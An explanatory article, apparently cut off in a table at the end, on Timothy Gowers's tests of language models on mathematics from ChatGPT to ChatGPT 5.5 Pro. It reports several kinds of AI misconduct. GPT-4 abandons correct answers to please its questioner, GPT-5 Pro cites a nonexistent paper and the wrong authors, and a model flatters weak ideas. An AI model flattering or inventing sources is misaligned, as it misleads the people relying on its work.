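# Timothy Gowers's public tests of ChatGPT and other language models on mathematics

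## Gowers's interest in automated proof and his first questions to ChatGPT, 2022 to early 2023

Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician at the University of Cambridge who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1998. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he has put mathematical questions to it and its successors and reported the answers on social media, on his blog and in papers. ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from a vast body of text how to continue a text. In early 2023 Gowers thought it worth telling his followers that ChatGPT had done a fair job of filling in a proof he had sketched. By 2026 he was giving its successors open research problems.

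Gowers's own research is in combinatorics and functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, credited him with carrying methods from each field into the other. Stefan Banach had asked whether every infinite-dimensional Banach space has the same structure as its hyperplanes, the subspaces with one dimension fewer, and Gowers constructed one that does not. He also found a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, the result that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every finite length. Banach's problem is an existence question, a question of whether an object with certain properties exists. Gowers later put several questions of this kind to LLMs.

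### The project on automatic proof

Gowers had thought about computers and proof for years before ChatGPT. In the abstract of his lecture *What are the Prospects for Automatic Theorem Proving?* (Gowers, 2015), he called progress "disappointing" because many problems that an averagely good undergraduate could solve were far beyond the best programs. But in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (Gowers, 2017), he said he believed computers would "probably surpass humans at finding proofs within a small number of decades".

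On 28 April 2022, Gowers announced his own project in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*. A grant from the Astera Institute would pay for a small group in Cambridge, at first for about three years. He described the approach as "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", which meant working out how people do a task in enough detail to program a computer to do it the same way. He contrasted this with machine learning, in which a program picks up a skill from examples and nobody has to know the rules. Machine learning, he wrote, was still weak at reasoning, carrying a skill from one task to another, learning from few examples, common sense, and whatever needs genuine understanding "as opposed to sophisticated mimicry". He later added a note admitting that he had not known about progress already made on some of these points.

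A small theorem illustrates the difficulty the project faced. Suppose a function f never sends two different points to the same place, and let f(A) be the set of places where f sends the points of a set A. The task is to prove that f(A ∩ B) = f(A) ∩ f(B). One direction is immediate. For the other, take a place y that lies in both f(A) and f(B). Then y = f(a) for some a in A, and y = f(b) for some b in B. Since f(a) = f(b), a and b are the same point. This point lies in A ∩ B, so y lies in f(A ∩ B).

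A student finds this with almost no false starts. A program, however, has many legal moves at every line: it can unfold any definition, bring in any known fact about sets, or introduce a new object. The moves branch into a search tree that soon becomes too big to explore, so the program has to prune it by dropping branches that look unpromising. In July 2022, in *Minutes*, his public record of the group's meetings, Gowers (2022) gave this theorem as an example of a problem just beyond the reach of ROBOT, an earlier proving program. He wanted the new program to prove that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, a standard result in a first analysis course, and thought that target was ambitious but not unrealistic.

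Gowers ruled out searching such trees by brute force, though faster computers might have managed it. His central question was how people find proofs with so little backtracking, and he wrote that letting a program try options no human would consider was "running away from this absolutely central question". He wanted an account of where each idea in a proof could have come from, which he called a "justified proof". This is why he asks how a machine reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right. A correct proof doesn't explain how anyone could have found it if a program reached it after a billion dead ends or copied it.

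Gowers expected many readers to object that machine learning would succeed first. *About*, the statement of aims for the Human-Oriented Automatic Theorem Proving project, concedes that parts of finding a proof may depend on pattern recognition, which suits statistical methods better than rules. Part of its answer is that several teams were already working on machine learning, so one more group was likely to add more by taking a different approach. A rule-based program might also get stuck at a new point, and a learning system could then take over the choices there.

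Gowers had long expected machines to overtake mathematicians, but his stated hopes for the next few years were modest. He thought there could soon be programs useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate, but programs that solved genuinely difficult problems were "a more distant dream". In 2022 he was not counting on LLMs to overtake mathematicians, and they played little part in the group's plans. On 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the group discussed whether LLMs might handle very easy school-level facts. In January 2023 Katie Collins, a member of the group, agreed to look into using an LLM at the front end, so that people could type in problems in ordinary language.

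### What a right answer can show

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until its probabilities match what follows in real text as nearly as possible. ChatGPT had further training. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) trace ChatGPT back to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company adjusted using people's judgements of its answers. When someone types a question, the service puts its own instructions in front of the user's words and passes the whole string through the model, as Mahowald explains in *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism*.

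No step in that procedure checks a proof. A Mathematical Association of America column called the design "word autocomplete on steroids" and warned that people instinctively assume fluent text has an intelligent author and compensate for many of its errors without noticing.

Some people conclude from this description that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in 2021. On this view, an LLM uses statistics about which words go together to reproduce the form of its training text, without understanding any of it. An LLM's proof would then resemble a proof because its training text contains many proofs.

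There was early evidence against the strongest version of this. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay of March 2023, pointed to small networks that had learned fully general methods for binary and modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2). These networks correctly answer sums that were not in their training data, so they cannot be looking the answers up. They prove that this kind of training can produce a general rule, but they were tiny models trained on a single task, so they don't settle whether ChatGPT had such a rule for any given piece of mathematics.

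Familiar questions are no help in deciding. Ask for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a program that works out the argument will get it right. So will a program that has absorbed hundreds of copies of Euclid's proof. In terms of probability, what a right answer tells us depends on the ratio

P(right answer | reasoning) / P(right answer | memory),

and for a famous theorem both numbers are close to 1, so the ratio is too, and a tester should believe afterwards roughly what he believed before. The ratio moves only when the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose the tester asks instead for a proof that there are infinitely many *even* primes. Someone who is thinking will object that 2 is the only one; a program that leans on the usual wording may produce Euclid's argument with an extra adjective. Even then one blunder is weak evidence, since inattentive people make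 it too. Nor are memory and reasoning exclusive, in people or in programs: most students' proofs are a remembered method fitted to a new case.

### The first posts

The record of Gowers's first questions is incomplete. His next blog post after the 2022 announcement, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, appeared more than three years later, in September 2025. He wrote about ChatGPT on Twitter, and the copies that survive elsewhere include his comments but not the questions or answers. The only record from December 2022 is an entry in the *Minutes*. On 2 December, two days after the launch, the group "talked quite a lot about ChatGPT", then spent most of the meeting on why some paths through a huge search tree are much easier to find than others.

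The first post whose wording survives dates from about 7 January 2023, and Frieder and colleagues quote it in their bibliography. Gowers wrote that ChatGPT's ridiculous mistakes were amusing, but that it was "more interesting to find out what it can do well". He had sketched a proof in "very rough outline" and left ChatGPT to supply the missing steps, and he said the result "wasn't bad".

That is faint praise, and without the proof itself nobody can judge whether it was fair. The form of the test also limits what it could show. By writing the outline, Gowers had already chosen a route and ruled out the others, which was the part of the work his project was about. ChatGPT had to supply the short steps in between, and short steps of a standard kind are common in textbooks. A decent result therefore suggested that ChatGPT might be useful as an assistant, but gave little evidence about whether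 it could find a proof.

On 22 February 2023 Gowers shared a thread by Paul Mainwood, calling it "one of the best ChatGPT threads I've seen" (Gowers, 2023). Mainwood (2023) described an LLM as a sophisticated statistical model and called someone else's post a "beautiful example to reveal the nature of an LLM". He added what he called an obvious extension, then more of the same, and remarked that one could go on all day. Gowers attached another example of "the phenomenon" that he had found himself. He credited Melanie Mitchell, one of the two writers he had recommended in 2022 on the limits of machine learning, with pointing out the phenomenon.

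The screenshots are missing from the copies, so it is unclear what the phenomenon was. Mainwood's remarks suggest that he could reproduce a failure at will by varying a question. That would matter more than a single slip, because a repeatable error is evidence of how ChatGPT produces its answers. The remarks also show that Gowers was looking that winter for what ChatGPT did well, while collecting cases that seemed to reveal its reliance on statistics.

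### Mathematicians mark ChatGPT's work

A handful of posts is too few to show how often ChatGPT was right. Frieder and colleagues tried to measure this in the same weeks with about 700 prompts, consisting of exercises from graduate textbooks, olympiad problems, integrals, proofs with a piece removed, and requests for definitions. Human experts marked each answer from 1 (ChatGPT had not understood the question) to 5 (completely correct). A 2 meant the answer was on topic but entirely wrong, and 3.5 counted as a pass. ChatGPT got one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up.

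They also took some care to guard against memorised answers. The integrals came from a public collection that stores them in an unusual notation, so ChatGPT was unlikely to have seen them in the form the testers used. The solutions in the olympiad book are so terse that repeating one would not show any grasp of the problem. Memorisation was a greater risk with the textbook exercises, which came from standard books that generations of students have worked through.

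ChatGPT averaged 3.2 over all prompts. It did best, at 4.3, when the testers described a mathematical object and asked for its name. It averaged 2.6 on the integrals, and none of its olympiad answers earned a 5 and only two earned a 4. When the testers repeated some of the olympiad problems and told it to work step by step, it made fewer small mistakes, but its average did not change. Frieder and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was "*inconsistently* bad at advanced mathematics" and most useful for looking things up.

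One of ChatGPT's worst answers came when it was asked for a function that is continuous at precisely one point. It offered f(x) = x² for x ≠ 0, with f(0) = 1, which is continuous everywhere except at 0. (A correct answer is the function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational.) ChatGPT had given a stock textbook example of a discontinuity and claimed that it had the requested property.

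Another prompt resembled Gowers's own January test. It contained a partial proof counting the invertible n × n matrices over a field with q elements by choosing the rows one at a time. The proof gave qⁿ − 1 choices for the first row, qⁿ − q for the second and qⁿ − q² for the third, and ChatGPT had to supply the general formula. The correct formula is the product of the factors qⁿ − qⁱ for i from 0 to n − 1. ChatGPT wrongly lowered the exponent of the first term in each successive factor, writing (qⁿ − 1)(qⁿ⁻¹ − q)(qⁿ⁻² − q²) and so on. For n = 2 the second factor is q − q, so this formula gives zero invertible 2 × 2 matrices, even though the identity matrix is invertible. But on other proofs with a gap, ChatGPT gave exactly the right equation, including the one that follows from the mean value theorem.

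The ratings fit the view that ChatGPT was a weak reasoner as well as they fit the parrot view. They fell roughly as a mathematician's estimate of the difficulty rose, which either view would predict, since harder problems are also rarer in print. A defender of the parrot view could also take support from ChatGPT's strength at recall and from its errors, which often had the shape of correct mathematics. The study did show that in January 2023 ChatGPT could not do graduate mathematics reliably, and that it was usually just as confident when it was wrong. The testers allowed only one attempt, so they did not query doubtful steps, as a mathematician naturally would. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which Gowers co-authored, examined that kind of exchange with models including GPT-4.

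## Where GPT-4 and GPT-4o went wrong, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in April and early May Gowers questioned it far more systematically than he had questioned ChatGPT that winter. Collins and colleagues published his case study with the full transcripts, so readers can compare his comments with what he typed and what GPT-4 answered, which they can't do with the surviving tweets.

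Gowers needed questions that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training text. He chose existence questions because it is easy to invent a "quirky" combination of properties that nobody has had a reason to write about. He also wanted to "turn the dial", making a question a little harder each time until the answers went wrong. A small change can cause errors if a model relies on remembered objects, but it should not if the model works from the stated properties.

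### Five of the questions

Gowers asked for a set of at least five primes whose size equals its smallest element. GPT-4 gave {5, 11, 17, 23, 29}, which is correct but an odd choice. Most people would start at 5 and take the next four primes, which gives {5, 7, 11, 13, 17}. Gowers pointed out that GPT-4's primes are evenly spaced, and that articles about evenly spaced primes often mention this set. He took it for a standard example from the literature that happened to fit.

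Gowers then changed "at least 5" to "at least 6". The size must be prime, so the smallest possible set has seven elements, and {7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29} works. GPT-4 gave {7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23}. Its answer correctly listed the size as six and the smallest element as 7, but in the same line concluded that the two numbers were equal. When Gowers wrote that 6 does not equal 7, GPT-4 replied that no such set could exist, because the smallest element would have to be "at least 6, which is not prime".

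Gowers thought this gave some support to the stochastic-parrot view. But he explained the evenly spaced primes by how often they appear in print, then explained the consecutive primes the same way, and an explanation that fits whichever set turns up is weak evidence. The false equation is better evidence, because anyone who had grasped the condition would have added 29.

Another conversation was a deliberate trap. Gowers asked for the integral of x³ cos x from −1 to 1. This function is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), so its positive and negative areas cancel and the integral is 0. GPT-4 ground through integration by parts, slipped near the end and needed help to reach 0, but when Gowers asked for an easier way it gave the right one. He then asked for the integral of x² − 1/3 over the same interval. GPT-4 correctly calculated 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Asked for a simple reason, it replied that this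 function was odd too, and offered a proof:

f(−x) = (−x)² − 1/3 = x² − 1/3 = −(x² − 1/3) = −f(x).

The third equals sign is false unless x² = 1/3. The function is even, so f(−x) = f(x), and its integral is zero only because Gowers chose the constant to make it so. He observed that "the function is odd" is almost always the right reply to a question of that form. The order of his questions also made the mistake more likely, because the same reply had been correct two answers earlier and was still in the text GPT-4 was continuing. GPT-4 might have done better if he had asked the second question on its own.

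A question about graphs showed more clearly where GPT-4 began to fail. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of the pairs, and the degree of a vertex is the number of lines that meet there. Gowers asked whether there is a graph with eight vertices, all of degree 3. GPT-4 gave the corners and edges of a cube, which is correct and again a standard example. Gowers then changed the degree to 5. GPT-4 worked out that the degrees would add up to 40, tried two well-known graphs that don't fit (one has 32 vertices), and concluded that no such graph exists because 40 is odd. After Gowers corrected that, it listed the neighbours of each vertex, but the lists were inconsistent, since A's included B but B's did not include A. Next it took the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices of degree 3, and removed two vertices, although removing vertices can never raise a degree.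 Its fourth answer was right, "probably with a slice of luck", in Gowers's words.

A quick way to build a graph with eight vertices, each of degree 5, is to arrange the vertices in a ring and join every pair that are not next to each other. Each vertex is then joined to all but two of the seven others, so its degree is 5. Gowers thought GPT-4 probably could not adapt a standard object in this way, and the transcript supports his view, at least for this conversation.

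He also asked GPT-4 whether one can choose a positive whole number n so that, for each k from 1 to 100, k divides n + k exactly. Since k is a multiple of itself, n only has to be a multiple of every k, so the least common multiple, LCM(1, 2, ..., 100), works. GPT-4 answered that there was no such n. Gowers led it to the conclusion that n must be a multiple of k, and it then proposed LCM(1, 2, ..., 100) − 1, with an argument that would have been correct without the −1. When he objected that n + 2 would then be odd, it again answered that no such n exists. Later he asked what would go wrong if n were the LCM itself. GPT-4 checked k = 1, 2 and 3, showed that n + 3 is a multiple of 3, and concluded that the condition therefore failed.

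Gowers wondered whether the −1 was an echo of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies primes together and adds 1, though he called the idea speculative. The −1 may have a more ordinary source in GPT-4's first reply, which misread the question as requiring n + 1 to be a multiple of the whole LCM and included the line n = LCM(1, 2, ..., 100) × m − 1. That line was still in the conversation when GPT-4 gave its example. If the −1 came from there, GPT-4 was repeating its own mistake, and the episode is weak evidence of what it had absorbed from books.

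GPT-4 began well on the fifth question, in which Gowers asked for the sum of log(1 − 1/r) from r = 2 to n. Since 1 − 1/r = (r − 1)/r, each term equals log(r − 1) − log r. When the terms are added, everything cancels except log 1 − log n, which is log(1/n). Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The question requires two tricks, rewriting the term and spotting the cancellation, and GPT-4's performance here was "more or less perfect".

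So he followed it with the sum of log(1/m(m + 1)), which looks as if it ought to telescope and doesn't. GPT-4 replaced each term with log(m/(m + 1)), a different quantity, and was back with almost the sum it had just done. Gowers took this as a strong sign that it had seen the first question in training. Finally he let f be any function, defined g(n) = f(n) − 2f(n + 1) + f(n + 2), and asked for g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(N). To solve this, write g(n) as f(n) − f(n + 1) minus f(n + 1) − f(n + 2). The first difference adds up to f(1) − f(N + 1) and the second to f(2) − f(N + 2), so the answer is

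f(1) − f(2) − f(N + 1) + f(N + 2).

GPT-4's answer was

f(1) − 2f(2) + f(N) − 2f(N + 1) + f(N + 2).

GPT-4 had split up the sum sensibly and noted that f(2) occurs once with a plus sign and twice with a minus, which leaves −f(2), but it then wrote −2f(2). Gowers saw immediately that the answer was wrong, because the problem is symmetric and the same number of terms should remain at each end. Another check is to let f equal 1 everywhere. Every g(n) is then 0, but GPT-4's formula gives −1.

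### Guessing first and justifying afterwards

Gowers's main complaint about GPT-4's constructions was that it named an object at once and then justified it, whether or not the object was right. A mathematician uses the conditions to narrow down what the object can be, and names it at the end. Gowers traced GPT-4's habit to the way mathematicians publish constructions, with "first the example, and then the verification that it works". Such text gives a reader, or a model in training, very little idea of how anyone found the example. He counted the habit as support for the stochastic-parrot view.

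Gowers asked GPT-4 for integers a and b that would make (1, 3, a, 7, 9, b, 13, 15) increasing but not evenly spaced. GPT-4 chose a = 5 and b = 11, the only increasing choice that is evenly spaced, then noticed that the gaps were all equal and changed b to 12. He then asked whether integers a, b and c could make (1, a, b, c, 14) evenly spaced. GPT-4 answered yes, let d be the gap, found that 4d = 13, and changed its answer to no.

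That second reply doesn't fit the parrot view well, because GPT-4 did the algebra correctly and drew the right conclusion from it. Its mistake was the "yes" at the start. An LLM only adds to the end of its text, so if it opens with a verdict, it does so before writing out the calculation that should decide it. Gowers tried to get round this by asking for a general strategy first, or by pretending to be a student who wanted hints. The answers improved somewhat, but not enough to change his conclusions.

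When GPT-4 did reach a right answer late in a conversation, Gowers had often supplied the idea. One question was whether the dyadic rationals, the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, can be matched one to one with all the fractions so that order is preserved. They can be matched by listing both sets and alternating between the lists, each time taking the first unmatched number from one list and giving it a partner in the corresponding gap in the other set. A partner is always available because both sets have a number between any two of their members. GPT-4 first said the matching was impossible, claiming that no dyadic rational lies between 1/4 and 1/2, though 3/8 does. It gave a convincing sketch of the matching argument only after Gowers had named the method and asked why one couldn't simply insist on the right order at each step.

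Still, he thought several answers were hard to dismiss as parroting. GPT-4 differentiated functions very competently, which suggested "at least some ability to generalise". He guessed that it was better at this than at arithmetic because its training text contained many more worked examples of differentiation, with explanations. The log(1 − 1/r) sum looked like another success, but GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions made it less convincing. His study therefore contains little positive evidence, but he was looking for the point where GPT-4 failed, which will always produce more failures than a random sample of questions would.

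### The same model in other hands

Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics, tested GPT-4 for the same paper and was more impressed. He took theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and varied them by asking for definitions, dropping assumptions or substituting numbers. One was Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the probability that a random quantity lies at least k standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k², for any k > 0. GPT-4's proof was worthless because it cited the inequality itself. But when Li substituted values for k, GPT-4 accepted √2 − 1 and rejected √2 − 2, which is negative. He concluded that in a couple of simple cases GPT-4 showed understanding "beyond mere memorisation".

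GPT-4 also gave up correct answers easily when questioned. Li asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² was greater than 0. GPT-4 apologised, stated that the value was 0, and in the same reply calculated it as about 0.34. Li suspected that this came from training on people's judgements of answers, which may teach a model that the person is usually right. If so, the same training may explain some of the retreats in Gowers's transcripts, such as when GPT-4 abandoned its example and declared that no n existed.

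Li's other main example is weaker evidence than he took it to be. The theorem concerns positive integers a and b such that no positive power of a equals a positive power of b, and it states that the logarithm of a to base b is irrational. GPT-4 gave the expected proof. Li asked whether the proof still worked for positive real numbers, GPT-4 answered that it did, and he counted this as a success. In fact the extended statement is false. Take a = 1/4 and b = 2. Positive powers of 1/4 are less than 1 and positive powers of 2 are greater than 1, so they never coincide, yet the logarithm is −2, which is rational. GPT-4 itself used this logarithm in its very next reply to show that logarithms can be negative, and neither it nor Li connected the two. (Even the original needs a to be greater than 1, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.)

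William Hart, a number theorist, contributed a third case study, and one of his examples counts against Gowers's view that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. Asked to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions for n and m greater than 1, GPT-4 observed that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1, and expanded (2k + 1)ⁿ as 1 + 2kn plus terms divisible by 4. Hart was impressed because separating the terms this way makes sense only if one already plans to look at remainders on division by 4. GPT-4 then dropped the 1 from 1 + aⁿ, and the proof failed. Hart asked for the proof many times, and each time GPT-4 gave a good strategy but made a new algebraic mistake.

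The paper also includes a survey in which people worked on undergraduate problems with one of three models, without knowing which, and rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness. GPT-4 averaged 5.65 in linear algebra, 5.62 in topology and 3.15 in number theory. Each average covers only a handful of problems, and some people gave full marks to wrong answers they couldn't check. Still, GPT-4 was clearly often right about standard material, which Gowers had deliberately avoided.

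His own study relied on one person to choose the questions, write the hints and interpret the replies, usually in a single conversation per question. Nobody outside OpenAI could check what text GPT-4 had been trained on. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a tester's expectations can affect both the probing and the interpretation. The transcripts show that GPT-4 could fail at very easy questions and give obvious nonsense as justification, but nobody measured how often it would do so on a fresh set of such questions.

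### An Olympiad medal and a missing corner

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The score would have earned a silver medal. Gowers, who had helped mark the solutions, wrote on social media that the result was well beyond what automatic provers had managed before. His main qualifications were that some problems had taken the program more than 60 hours, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, and that people had first translated the questions into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. He did not think the translation diminished the achievement, since the program had done the essential mathematics. The long running times mattered more to him, but he expected them to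 fall. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental LLMs from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

AlphaProof was a specialised system whose proofs all had to pass Lean's checks, whereas the model in ChatGPT had no such check. On 4 September 2024, six weeks after the Olympiad thread, Gowers reported a puzzle that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had got wrong. The puzzle was whether 3 × 1 rectangles can cover a 7 × 7 grid with one corner square removed. GPT-4o answered that they cannot, because the numbers of black and white squares are unequal.

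A 7 × 7 grid with one corner square removed is easy to tile with 3 × 1 rectangles. Two rectangles laid end to end fill the six squares left in the row with the missing corner. Below that row are seven columns, each six squares high, and two upright rectangles fill each column. That uses 2 + 14 = 16 rectangles, which cover all 48 squares.

GPT-4o's reason was wrong as well. If the full grid is coloured like a chessboard, it has 25 squares of the corners' colour and 24 of the other, so removing a corner leaves 24 of each. Unequal numbers wouldn't have mattered anyway, because a 3 × 1 rectangle always covers two squares of one colour and one of the other. For example, a 3 × 3 square has five squares of one colour and four of the other, and three rectangles cover it.

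The argument belongs to a different, well-known puzzle, which asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. For 3 × 1 rectangles, the argument needs three colours, arranged in diagonal stripes so that each rectangle covers one square of each. If Gowers had removed the square next to the corner instead, the colour counts would have been 17, 16 and 15, and the correct answer would have been no.

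Gowers compared the failure to what happens with altered river-crossing puzzles. In the original, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat with the cabbage. People had found that LLMs often recited the old solution even when the story was changed to remove the difficulty. The problem continued after GPT-4o. In *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, a blogger told ChatGPT 5 that he was planning a riverside picnic with a goat and a cabbage when a wolf turned up. He mentioned no boat and no wish to cross, but ChatGPT 5 told him to take the goat across first.

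One question about tiling can't show that GPT-4o was unable to reason about tilings in general. But it is stronger evidence of borrowing than most of the 2023 examples, because GPT-4o supported its wrong answer with a recognisable argument from a similar puzzle, and counting the squares would have shown that the answer was wrong. Eight days later OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which directly addressed the tendency to give the answer first.

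On 22 May 2025, Gowers gave a lecture called *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* (Gowers, 2025) at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. *Tim Gowers and Norman Wildberger Playing With Robots*, a blog post that appears to describe the lecture, calls some of the ChatGPT answers he showed "hilarious". According to the post, he blamed the literature for leaving out most of the process by which people find proofs, a complaint he had made about examples in 2023. The models were changing quickly, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes 2025 as the year when mathematicians who had dismissed them as too error-prone began using them to prove new results.

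## From a useful lemma to an open problem: GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and that autumn Gowers wrote on Twitter that he had "crossed an interesting threshold". While working on a proof, he needed a statement that looked true. He asked GPT-5 about it instead of trying to prove it himself, and about 20 seconds later he had a proof, which relied on a lemma he had never heard of. He guessed that he would have needed about an hour to find a proof himself, but stressed that this was a very rough guess. He concluded that mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research "but AI still needs us".

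In 2023 he had mostly asked GPT-4 questions that he could already answer. This time he wanted the answer.

### What became of the lemma

Gowers gave a longer account in his contribution to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper collects cases in which GPT-5 had helped, and half of its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, but Gowers's chapter is cautious.

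Gowers had a function f and a complicated operation T, and he wanted to show that the sequence f, Tf, T²f, ... converges. It was enough to find a compact set containing the whole sequence, meaning a set in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. He first considered all functions that lie under a fixed bell curve, but a sequence of these can oscillate faster and faster and have no convergent subsequence. Fast oscillation shows up in a function's Fourier transform, which records how much of each frequency the function contains. So he asked GPT-5 about functions for which both the function and its Fourier transform lie under the curve. After 22 seconds it gave him a proof that this set is compact, using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which roughly requires that the functions neither drift off to infinity nor oscillate arbitrarily fast. He now estimated that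 this had saved him between one and three hours.

One of his research students then noticed that, by a theorem of Hardy, the only functions that meet both conditions for the curve Gowers had named are multiples of the curve itself. GPT-5's proof was correct, but the set of functions it dealt with was too small to be useful.

Gowers then asked about wider curves, of the form Ce^(−cx²) with c less than 1/2. GPT-5 replied that the set was no longer compact and cited the Hermite functions, a standard family in Fourier analysis. He accepted this, and began to doubt it only while writing his account. Each Hermite function lies under a curve of this form, but C has to keep growing along the family. His question required one C for all of them, so the example fitted only a looser reading of it. GPT-5 Pro, a version that spends longer on each answer, confirmed his doubt with a short proof. If hₙ is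 the nth Hermite function, the integral of x²hₙ(x)² is n + 1/2, which grows without limit, whereas a fixed curve would keep it bounded.

GPT-5 Pro then argued that the set was compact after all, citing a nonexistent paper for one step. When Gowers complained, it cited a real paper that contained the result he needed, but named the wrong authors. His collaborators later noticed that T might map a function out of the set, so it was unclear whether even the corrected lemma was enough. Gowers still thought the exchange had greatly sped up a significant step, but his estimate of one to three hours covers only the first answer, which he could not use.

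His other example concerned cliques, sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. The largest clique in a random graph with n vertices usually has about 2 log₂ n vertices. Gowers had heard a problem about whether a fast algorithm can flag graphs with no clique of (3/2) log₂ n vertices while leaving almost all graphs unflagged. He tried to build graphs that any such algorithm would miss, with no large cliques but otherwise looking random. In one attempt the vertices were sets of odd size, and he joined two of them if they had an even number of elements in common. GPT-5 Pro pointed out that the table of joined pairs would have far fewer linearly independent rows than a random graph's, which a computer can check quickly. Next he took random directions in space and joined those at obtuse angles, and it replied that the graph would contain too many triples with no joins. It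 dismissed each idea within seconds, "always softening the blow first by telling me that it liked the idea".

When Gowers asked a more open-ended question about the same problem, the answers did not help. When he offered sketchy ideas of his own, he tended to get praise and details that failed under scrutiny. He described LLMs as "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators", and judged them by the rule he uses when supervising PhD students. He becomes a joint author if he struggles with the problem and finds something that took more than standard expertise, but not if he has a helpful idea in conversation because it comes more naturally to him than to the student. He wrote in Bubeck and colleagues' collection that LLMs could now play the knowledgeable supervisor for him but had not yet earned joint authorship.

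### Nathanson's question about sumsets

On 8 May 2026, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers announced "a fairly large revision" of his assessment. He had looked for problems in a common kind of combinatorics paper, in which someone introduces a new quantity and asks far more questions about it than they have time to think through. Some of these questions are probably not very hard. He chose a paper by the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, the text of talks given that February and March.

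Nathanson studies sumsets. If A is a set of integers, A+A is the set of all sums of two elements of A, including each element plus itself. For A = {0, 1, 2, 3}, the sums are the seven numbers from 0 to 6. Four elements form ten such pairs, so a set of four can have at most ten sums. A set reaches its maximum if no two different pairs have the same sum, and is then called a Sidon set. More generally, the h-fold sumset hA is the set of all sums of h elements of A, with repetition allowed. R(h, k) is the set of all sizes that hA can have when A has k elements. For h = 2, every size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2 occurs, so R(2, 4) = {7, 8, 9, 10}.

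In *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory*, Nathanson (2026) showed that for h = 2, every possible size can be realised by a set of k numbers between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. He asked whether some fixed power of k could replace the exponential 2ᵏ. When k = 4 his bound is 15, but the numbers from 0 to 6 are enough, since {0, 1, 2, 3}, {0, 1, 2, 4}, {0, 1, 2, 5} and {0, 1, 4, 6} have 7, 8, 9 and 10 distinct sums.

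The exponential comes from the choice of Sidon set. Powers of 2 always form a Sidon set, but they are not the narrowest choice. {1, 2, 4, 8} and {0, 1, 4, 6} both have ten sums, and the second is slightly narrower. The difference grows quickly with the size of the set. Ten powers of 2 run from 1 to 512, while the Sidon set {0, 1, 6, 10, 23, 26, 34, 41, 53, 55} also has ten elements and ends at 55.

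After 17 minutes and 5 seconds, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had replaced 2ᵏ − 1 with a bound that grows like k². It combined an efficient Sidon set with a run of evenly spaced numbers and one extra number for fine adjustment. No bound can grow more slowly than k², because a Sidon set of k numbers has k(k + 1)/2 different sums, and numbers between 0 and N have at most 2N + 1 possible sums, so N must be at least about k²/4. Gowers checked the argument himself. ChatGPT also easily handled a variant that excludes sums of an element with itself.

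Efficient Sidon sets are as standard as the graphs GPT-4 had used in 2023, but ChatGPT used them where they suited the problem. Gowers believed that Nathanson's proof, which builds its sets step by step, amounts to the same construction with powers of 2 in place of an efficient Sidon set. The improvement is obvious once someone has described the proof that way, but he could not tell whether ChatGPT had described it that way.

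### From exponential to polynomial

For larger h, the possible sizes can have gaps. Three numbers have at least seven and at most ten different threefold sums, and Nathanson had proved that no set of three has exactly eight. Let N(h, k) be the smallest N for which sets of k numbers between 0 and N produce every size in R(h, k). Gowers credited Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with an exponential bound on N(h, k), though Nathanson credits the general bound to Noah Kravitz and himself. Rajagopal's main result completely described R(h, k) when k is large enough compared with h. His proof also provided constructions that ChatGPT could try to shrink.

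Gowers was much less optimistic about this problem. The exchange went as follows.

| Gowers's request | ChatGPT's time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the bound for general h | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2 |
| Write it up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | A text that Rajagopal thought looked correct |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | An optimistic outline with some technical statements unchecked |
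| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | The check |
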